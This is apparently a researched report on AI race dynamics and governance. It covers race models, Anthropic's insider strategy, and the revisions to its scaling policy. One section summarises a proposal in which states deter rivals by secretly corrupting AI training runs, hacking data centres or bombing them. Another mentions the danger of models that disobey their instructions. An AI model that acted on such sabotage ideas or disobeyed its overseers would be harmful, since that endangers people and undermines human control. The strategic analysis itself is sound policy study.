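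The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several actors can do something that affects everybody. Each actor estimates, with some error, whether the act would be good. The act happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic actor decides for all. This is true even when all the actors want what is best for everyone and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner did, thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

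If *N* actors judge independently, and each has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten actors and a 10% chance of error, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If they agree to be bound by a majority vote, the danger almost disappears:

| Number of actors, each with a 10% chance of error | Chance that at least one acts | Chance that a majority votes to act |
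|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.01% |

The figures depend on the errors being independent. AI developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they may all make the same mistake. If their errors matched perfectly, the chance would be 10% in every row, with or without a vote.

A vote among those able to act can also go wrong by leaving people out. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people could have developed the ability to act but stopped because they thought the project was a bad idea. This applies to frontier AI, where many of the people most opposed to building it have chosen not to. People who will be affected may also deserve a vote, even if they could never have acted themselves.

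When actors cannot consult each other, each can allow for the curse by asking how good the act would be if everyone else had judged it more harshly. In one of the paper's examples, where the true values of possible acts and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor should proceed whenever its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four.

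The same arithmetic counts against agreements that need everyone's consent. If ten governments must all ratify a good treaty, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it bad, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. A pivotal process that relies on unanimity can fail this way. A treaty that takes effect once most of the important countries have joined is less likely to.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support such caution. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents who ignored their contemporaries brought about much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the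 successes better than the failures, and that past societies were so deferential that some extra unilateral action did them good. Even if the objection is right about history, it may not apply to pivotal acts, because a society that can learn from a bad leak or a failed invention and try again may not get another attempt after a failed pivotal act.

### A lead for democracies

A state has courts, an army and some claim to speak for its citizens, so a national lead avoids several objections to a private one. Amodei set out a plan for such a lead in an essay that Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) quotes at length. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and deny adversaries the equipment they need. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. As more countries joined,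 the remaining opponents would eventually do better to give up the contest and accept the same offer.

Amodei does not think this conflicts with his worry about racing. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were neck and neck at every stage, both would be rational to keep pushing the technology forward. A lead gives the coalition time to work on safety, but pausing shortens the lead. If the coalition is nine months ahead and pauses for six, it has three months left.

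In *2028 AI leadership* (2026), Anthropic hopes that democracies can secure a "commanding lead" by 2028 and so avoid a close race. It warns that China could remain near the frontier if American policymakers loosen chip restrictions or fail to build on the existing lead. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate hearing that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor the United States could control. The policy these arguments support would also help Anthropic against Chinese competitors.

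In late 2026 the United States was clearly ahead in computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. That figure compares two sites, not the countries' total capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less efficient. The gap between models is smaller than 7% suggests, since the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so outsiders can't measure the full gap.

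This evidence supports Amodei's claim that a lead is possible and that chips matter to it. It gives less support to the claim that a lead will make its holder careful. American companies were still racing each other in 2026 despite the country's advantage, and Trump rejected a slowdown. A national lead removes one reason to hurry, but someone still has to get that country's companies to use the extra time to be careful.

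The plan also relies on the winners behaving well. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei wants democracies to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Military superiority would let them ignore that limit, at least abroad, so their own laws and voters have to enforce it.

### Tegmark's suicide race

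Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who has worked on AI safety since 2017, thinks that nobody can win the race Amodei describes. He calls it a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either crosses the finish line, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. He believes AI developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and that a Western rush would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, with both sides neglecting safety.

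Tegmark would have each country develop "tool AI", meaning controllable systems built for specific goals such as designing drugs or reducing road deaths. Governments would set safety standards for AI as they already do for medicines and aircraft. An AGI developer would have to give a numerical safety guarantee, much as a nuclear operator must show that the risk of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year. Nobody could deploy AGI until a developer met that requirement, and the riskiest development would stop until then too. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow.

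*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, reaches a similar conclusion about national self-interest. It argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain, and neglect the alternatives.

Amodei and Tegmark disagree mainly about how likely a leading democracy is to lose control of its AI, and how likely an autocracy with the lead is to use it to entrench itself permanently. Someone who puts the first probability at 5% and the second at 50% has reason to race, but would stop if the figures were reversed. As in Grace's two-player model, a government acts on its own estimate of the danger, whether or not that estimate is right, so Tegmark's plan needs leaders in both countries to share his view of AGI.

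The gap in computing power helps Tegmark's case because, if China could not catch up quickly, the United States could adopt strict standards first without immediately losing its lead. But China has less reason to accept permanent limits while it is behind, since they might lock in its disadvantage. Xi's description of Amodei's slowdown proposal as a "Cold War playbook" suggests that Chinese leaders do not distinguish American calls for safety from the American effort to stay ahead.

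### Deterrence by sabotage

The state that is behind could also attack. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no major power would let a rival win a decisive advantage. The lagging state might start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Each government would know that others could do the same to its projects, so none would openly bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

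On this view, a crash programme to win the race is dangerous even if the AI would be safe, because a rival may strike before the programme is finished. Its proponents want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and give each other enough information to avoid attacking by mistake.

Deterrence works only if a rival sees the danger in time, which is harder with AI than with missiles. No single event marks the approach of superintelligence, and satellites can detect little of the software progress inside a company. Recursive self-improvement might happen faster than a government could notice it and agree on a response. Governments might also attack over a project that posed no such threat, and start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

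China's position in late 2026 makes sabotage more tempting, because a country with much less computing power may find it easier to slow its rival than to catch up. The largest American data centres are easy to find. But Chinese officials know less about the unreleased models than about the buildings, so they could strike too late or hit the wrong project. Amodei hopes that adversaries will eventually accept a bargain, but that depends on them waiting while the coalition pulls ahead.

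### One Western project or several

A government that wants a lead must also decide whether to merge its country's AI projects. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought compared a single project with the existing field of several companies, and found it very uncertain which would be better.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but a large government project might alarm China and intensify the international race. A single project would give thieves fewer places to attack and bring in help from the security services, though foreign spies would also focus on it. The clearest difference is that a merger would concentrate power. Several companies compete for customers and staff and can expose each other's misconduct, while whoever controls the only project faces few such checks and would find a coup easier. Forethought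 tentatively opposed merging, mainly for that reason.

If the United States has a large lead over China, the arguments for and against merging American AI companies into a single project both become stronger. When the closest competitors are other American companies, merging them removes more of the pressure to hurry, and the single project can use more of its lead to work on safety. But a single project far ahead of China would have no strong competitor at home or abroad, so the people in charge would come closer to a decisive strategic advantage than anyone would if several projects were competing.

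Replacing five independent companies with one project would also reduce the unilateralist's curse. On the figures used above, the chance that somebody wrongly takes a harmful step would fall from 41% to 10%, but nobody could then correct the remaining project. If three allied governments shared control and each had to approve a dangerous step, all three would wrongly approve it only 0.1% of the time, assuming their errors were independent. They would also block a good step 27% of the time, which matters if the project needs to act quickly.

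## Influence from inside an AI company

Even without authority over others, an AI company can make AI safer by building its own models carefully, giving competitors reasons to copy it, and using what it learns to persuade governments. Its employees can push it to do these things. Anthropic is the main test of this strategy because its founders started it in 2021 to reduce the risk from the whole industry's models, not only its own.

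### What insiders can do

Researchers need capable models to study the most worrying behaviour. Amodei compares alignment work on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Staff at a frontier company can examine the newest models before outsiders.

They also help decide who gets a dangerous model first. Mowshowitz's *AI #163* (thezvi, April 2026) described how Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found critical security holes in every major operating system and browser. Because Anthropic was not far behind the frontier, it had such a model to withhold from the public, and it gave the model to cybersecurity companies so that they could repair the holes.

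Karnofsky told Wiblin that a frontier company can also help by informing the world, even if no competitor changes anything. It can see how people use its models and how the models behave in tests, and publish what it finds. People also listen when an insider gives a warning. After Amodei called for a slowdown in a September 2026 essay, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would need. An employee can also get attention by leaving. Alberto credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream, but he notes that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of the company's share sale.

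A developer that supports a law makes it harder for others to call the law unworkable. Quartz reports that Amodei has cited California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as early templates for regulation. But a developer's access to legislators can also weaken a law. In autumn 2026 somebody leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not think it clearly better than no bill. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise that part. By November Amodei was writing that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. Outside critics seem to have influenced the company at least as much as its own safety staff.

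Those staff influence decisions mostly by persuading managers, who can turn them down. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky describes advising Anthropic on which threats to prepare for, how secure it should be and how to revise its safety policy. He also wanted a plan to stop people from using AI to grab power, and hoped to "pitch the company on" it.

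### The race to the top, step by step

Amodei insists that the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. It means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then letting market pressure spread it:

1. A company adopts a practice that its competitors lack, and still does well commercially.
2. The practice attracts staff. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and Amodei says many of them joined because of something responsible the company was known for.
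3. At Amodei's request, the recruits tell the companies they turned down what made them choose Anthropic.
4. Those companies become interested, because they are losing people they wanted to hire.
5. Once several companies follow the practice, a government can require it of the rest.

Amodei says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

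Mowshowitz sees a problem with the third step. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to seem like a good cultural fit, so they may name a responsible practice as their reason even if they wanted the salary or the best model. The company they turn down then overestimates how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. But a competitor that found out would have less reason to keep up an expensive practice.

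The clearest recent case of one company copying another did not involve recruits. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators in his reply to Amodei's essay. The White House accord then recommended similar steps to the whole industry. So a practice can spread from one company to national policy within weeks, but companies may not carry it out in full. According to thezvi, neither company has given evaluators everything that employees can see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

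### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which competition makes everyone less safe. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winning AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

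Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

If two teams have μ and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable either team is, they choose the same *s* in equilibrium and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which here is ε. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, or *s*, so the team gains ε*s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra ε risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is 1/2. Neither team then wants to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

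With a third team, cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning by as much as before, but each team expects to win only a third of the time, so it expects to bear the extra risk less often. The expected loss from cutting corners falls to ε/3, safety falls to 1/3, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. In general, the equilibrium is *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1 (total safety).

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level *s* depends on the enmity between teams, *e*, and on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to be less safe by more than Δ, so its payoff would be at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The second team no longer gains by overtaking when these payoffs are equal, so the leader can be as safe as Δ/*e* and still win. With full enmity (*e*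 = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows twice as much safety and the risk is 40%.

With μ equal to 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | Enmity 1, capabilities public | Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | Enmity 0.5, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
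| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the risk in every column. They can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. But the benefit is small. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge.

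Anthropic's founders did the opposite. Wiblin recalls that OpenAI and DeepMind were the main developers in 2019 and that Anthropic joined them in 2021. If that took the field from two teams to three, it raised the risk by 17 percentage points, according to the first column. To bring the risk back to 50%, the new team would have to reduce enmity from 1 to 2/3, or raise μ from 1 to 1.5 so that skipping precautions gives less of an advantage. Anthropic can claim to have tried both. When Karnofsky looks for safety measures that hardly slow a company down, he is in effect trying to raise μ.

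Amodei would also dispute the 2013 model's formula for the score, which subtracts safety from capability, because his story about recruits implies that some precautions help a company win. Each view can be correct for different precautions. A published safety policy may attract researchers, but nobody has shown that a year's delay would. The precautions that matter most near the end of a race are likely to be the ones that take a lot of time, and for those the model seems closer to the truth.

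The model also assumes that the teams all understand the danger, choose their safety level once, and never learn from each other or answer to a government. It shows that adding a careful team can make a disaster more likely even if no team wants one, but its percentages are not estimates of the real risk.

### When competitors can respond

Companies can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research improves at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms in the model race if this risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself, so the outcome depends on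 what each firm expects the other to do.

Profit-seeking firms can be willing to accept a very high level of risk. Suppose that two firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, that safety research moves at half the racing speed, and that the danger is the same however far capability exceeds the safe level. Keeping to the safe pace then lowers each firm's annual profit growth by 5 percentage points. If the firms are level with each other, they do better at the safe pace only when racing carries more than about a 5% annual risk of disaster. This model assumes that firms care only about their own profits. Owners who also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower level of risk.

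Secrecy makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that can hide its best system until release can build up a lead before its competitor reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could not respond to what they learned. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, and each stays slow partly because it fears that its competitor will start racing again. That is closer to how AI companies behave, and it is a good argument for letting outside evaluators see unreleased models.

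A careful company may also do harm by pulling ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to develop less safely. In its simplest game, each player is either always safe or always unsafe. The only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe if unsafe development carries less than about a 51% risk of disaster, and for both to be safe if the risk is above 92%. Amodei wants Anthropic in front because a leader can get others to adopt safer practices, but the companies it overtakes may respond by taking more risks.

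### Why Carlsmith joined

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution. Carlsmith published a long account of the reasons for the move and the objections to it, and was not sure the decision was right.

He thought he was well suited to the job and that it would matter more as models became more capable. He also wanted to see the pressures inside a frontier company after writing about them from a distance for years. He thought such a company could do useful things that few others can, including aligning frontier models and sharing the methods, demonstrating frightening model behaviour, and supporting regulation or a pause. He was wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing these things at a crippling cost to its business. He also saw a weakness in his own project, because he thought most of the danger from misalignment comes from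 models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions do not help with that.

Anthropic may do more harm than good by intensifying the race. Carlsmith's best guess was that it does more good, because he felt worse when he imagined the industry without it. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He also argued that whether the company does net harm does not settle what one person should do. An employee usually adds to whatever the organisation is already doing, so a company's harmfulness counts against working there, but some people do good work inside harmful institutions.

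Working at an AI company can limit a person's independence. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval before publishing anything about his work there, though he could write about everything else as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. This gives the company a veto over what he publishes on the subject where he is now most worth hearing. He said that no longer being able to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

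So many safety researchers have joined Anthropic that they may start to think alike, hesitate to criticise the company, and leave universities, governments and nonprofits short of people. Carlsmith accepted that he was making this worse, but he thought his particular job was much more useful at Anthropic than it would be elsewhere, a reason many other recruits could also give.

**Distorted views.** Colleagues and money can both change what a person believes. Carlsmith hoped that having published his main views beforehand would help, and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed. Shares are a harder problem, because an employee who holds them could lose their savings if the company followed their advice to stop. When a reader urged him to refuse them, he replied that he would accept them for now and keep the question open. He mentioned the good that donations could do, but also his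 own security and the possibility of having children. This is the least satisfactory of his answers, because the conflict would be greatest when his advice mattered most.

People may trust Anthropic more because Carlsmith, who is known for worrying about AI risk, works there. He tried to prevent this by stating his concerns bluntly. He put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits and said that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic or any of its competitors to try. He thought that a time might come when Anthropic should leave the race, and wished he were more confident that it would.

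These statements didn't satisfy everyone. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira interviewed Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to pause frontier AI. Elmore called Carlsmith a "sellout" and said that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. Her complaint applies even to an employee who does excellent work, because the company can cite that employee in its own defense. Carlsmith's job title is also more visible than his warning, which is in a long essay.

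### Running both races

Elmore's charge is partly moral, and Karnofsky has tried to answer it. He agrees that people should not litter just because everyone else does, since the street would be clean if everybody who reasoned like them stopped. He would accept the same argument against racing if AI developers reasoned alike in this way, but he thinks most of them would carry on whatever he did. He compares his situation to being surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, where a person who fights back has not betrayed an agreement with the tigers.

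Karnofsky accepts that a walkout by everyone worried about AI would have slowed progress more if it had happened ten years earlier, when they made up more of the field. He still doubts that it would have been worthwhile, because researchers were not doing much with the time they had then. He does not claim that everyone concerned about safety should join an AI company as he did. Nonprofits have a neutrality that companies lack, though he could not have been neutral even at a nonprofit, because his wife is Anthropic's president.

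Karnofsky's argument depends on the other developers being as indifferent as he says. He told Wiblin that he would have "egg on [his] face" if it turned out they secretly wanted to slow down. A year later Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. They may have been sincere, or they may have been endorsing a slowdown they did not expect to happen. If they were sincere, the race was more of a coordination problem than Karnofsky believed, and a careful company could have done more good by seeking an agreement earlier.

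Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards safer practices, and that its competitors follow it in both. He adds that, by Amodei's account, a company can lead on safety from second place, so Anthropic could give up some speed and keep much of the benefit. But the complaints listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* include the company's comment, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place".

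### The record so far

Safety frameworks are the best evidence that one company's practices spread. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks. In 2025, about two years after Anthropic's policy, California passed SB 53, which legally requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

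Anthropic cannot take all the credit, because the nonprofit now called METR helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and governments were pressing companies for safety plans before the Seoul summit. Frameworks can also spread widely without committing companies to much, and some commitments have weakened. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its own policy. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the SB 53 framework is weaker and places no binding limits on how the company uses models internally. Anthropic has since loosened its own policy, dropping a promise to stop unilaterally.

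Calvin and Amodei each list things Anthropic has done. Amodei's list includes delaying Mythos, aggressively filtering out dangerous biology, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the US defence department over how it could use Claude. Calvin's includes $500 billion of deals for computing power, a team to design Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, with Claude leading 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were costly, though he suspects Anthropic had to make some of them for other reasons. The two lists are compatible, because a company pursuing both races would do the things on both.

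Meanwhile, development sped up. Amodei says that AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies in four years. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $30 billion by early April. This growth gave the company more influence over the industry's practices, but also gave investors a reason to fund more computing power at Anthropic and its competitors.

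An AI company's success makes it harder to trust its judgment about how fast it should move. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf believes that technologies develop in whatever direction the money goes unless regulation changes the incentives. On that view, an honest chief executive can't replace a regulator, because the incentives will remain when someone else has the job.

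### A world without Anthropic

Whether Anthropic has reduced the risk depends on what would have happened without it. The blogger Scott Alexander has imagined a history in which nobody who cared about alignment started an AI company. Chips would still have become cheaper, and training an equivalent of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on modern chips costs only about $20. He argues that somebody would eventually have built such models, and that the leading companies might have been Meta and a Google without DeepMind. That world might have reached today's capabilities a few years later, with fewer company leaders who took the danger seriously.

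Alexander imagines an industry without any of the safety-minded founders, but the case for Anthropic depends on imagining one without Anthropic alone. OpenAI and DeepMind already existed when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Had they stayed, they might have made OpenAI more careful, or they might have sped up its work and lost the arguments about safety. Carlsmith cautions that anyone who imagines the industry without Anthropic must also imagine what its staff would be doing. Hundreds of them might have worked for governments or nonprofits, which could then have written the first safety frameworks themselves.

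OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic. We can't tell from the timing whether OpenAI was copying Anthropic or both were responding to METR and the same governments. It is just as hard to tell how much of the acceleration in AI development Anthropic caused. Its products pushed competitors to move faster, but cheaper computing and growing investment would have pushed them anyway.

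Insiders could answer some smaller questions. OpenAI's records from September 2026 might show why it matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within days, and whether it had already planned to. Companies that lost recruits to Anthropic could check what reasons those recruits gave and what management did next. Amodei's account of the race to the top relies on thousands of such conversations, but the public has only his description of them.

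## Limits that companies set on themselves

A company that gains influence over AI can later misuse it or stop being careful. Several companies have tried to guard against this by limiting their own freedom. They have published safety promises, given people with no financial stake power over their boards, and halted work for weeks at a time.

A constraint is anything that makes it hard or costly for a holder of influence to misuse it. Four questions help to show how strong one is:

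1. Who can trigger it?
2. Who can check that the company kept it?
3. What would it cost to undo?
4. Has it held when keeping it was expensive?

The conditions on a bank loan are usually effective limits on the borrower. The contract caps how much more the borrower can owe, auditors check the accounts, and the lender can demand its money back if the borrower exceeds the cap. Lenders have driven firms into bankruptcy by doing this. A chief executive's promise to stop if AI becomes too dangerous is a much weaker limit, because the same person decides what counts as too dangerous and can withdraw the promise.

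### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic built its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to protect that model better against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for the next stage, and left the higher levels largely undefined. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would pause training or deployment until the safeguards caught up.

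In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the policy would lead its staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. When a model crossed a threshold, the company would use the evidence to persuade competitors and governments to act too. It also hoped that governments would be helping by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company.

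The best-supported part of this account is the promise's effect on Anthropic's own staff. To meet ASL-3, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. The promise therefore changed what Anthropic built, but Anthropic says the cost was reasonable, so this was a mild test of the promise.

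Anthropic found it harder than expected to tell when a model had reached a threshold. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but it had little evidence to persuade a competitor or a legislator to do the same.

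Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report the company's own argument that this gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, since doing so could mean a costly pause. A harsher penalty can therefore weaken a constraint if the company facing the penalty also decides whether it applies.

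The policy was also easy to change. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had defended if-then commitments as something like the rough first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. He suggested that critics should worry less about the lack of rigour and more about how often companies revised their frameworks. Anthropic has revised its policy often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers nine versions, and these changes did most to alter how tightly the policy bound the company:

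| Date and version | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 (1.0) | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 (2.0) | It may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| March 2025 (2.1) | It drops a promise to define the tests for each level before building models that need the level below |
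| May 2025 (2.2) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| February 2026 (3.0) | It drops the promise to pause |
| April 2026 (3.1 and 3.2) | It adds that it may still choose to pause, and lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve outside reviewers |
| July 2026 (3.4) | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance |

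Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, two months after dropping that promise and about a week after narrowing the security standard. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later pointed out that it had set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but it had not produced the detailed warning tests it originally promised. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the company made these revisions because it had learned from experience or because the rules were about to constrain it.

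### Whether to pause alone

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company dropped the promise mainly because the risk to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would "set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

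Anthropic had a practical reason too. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, and considers the standard impossible to meet for now without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

Critics reply that the promise was meant for exactly this case. Anthropic's competition in 2026 was no surprise, and a promise to stop is easy to keep unless others keep going. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) that many people who worry about AI had treated the policy as a compromise. They could accept Anthropic's work at the frontier because the company had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

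Anthropic's staff had encouraged this reading. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, scolded a sceptic who said that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, recalls that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Unlike Odysseus, though, Anthropic could release itself, because its board could approve a new version of the policy.

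The critics' case is strongest for the 2023 text, whose only exception was for something like a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was less careful, provided that Anthropic added little risk, acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 goes further by allowing Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy began with strong safeguards that the company could lower if others did not match them, whereas the new one begins with weaker safeguards that the company will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

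Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to drop its old policy, which he considers unworkable, and he does not think it should have paused just because it had once promised to. But he thinks people should hold the company responsible for having made the promise, from which it benefited. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but also came round to the change. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they preferred an honest retreat to a promise that the company would break or explain away. They still regret the loss of a signal to governments, which would notice if a leading company stopped work because its own model was too dangerous. A published report admitting an unacceptable risk would probably have much less effect. They also worry that some of the eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken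 theirs.

Anthropic's reason is plausible for a long pause by a single company, but it has no obvious limit. As long as one competitor is less careful, Anthropic could use the same reasoning to justify continuing at almost any level of danger, and Mowshowitz expects companies to use it as a universal excuse. Dropping the promise also did the company little harm apart from the loss of trust. Nine months later, investors bought $81 billion of its shares.

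### What replaced the promise

An appendix to version 3.0 says what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. The final row below describes a situation that the appendix leaves out:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
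| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay, though by version 3.4 Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" |

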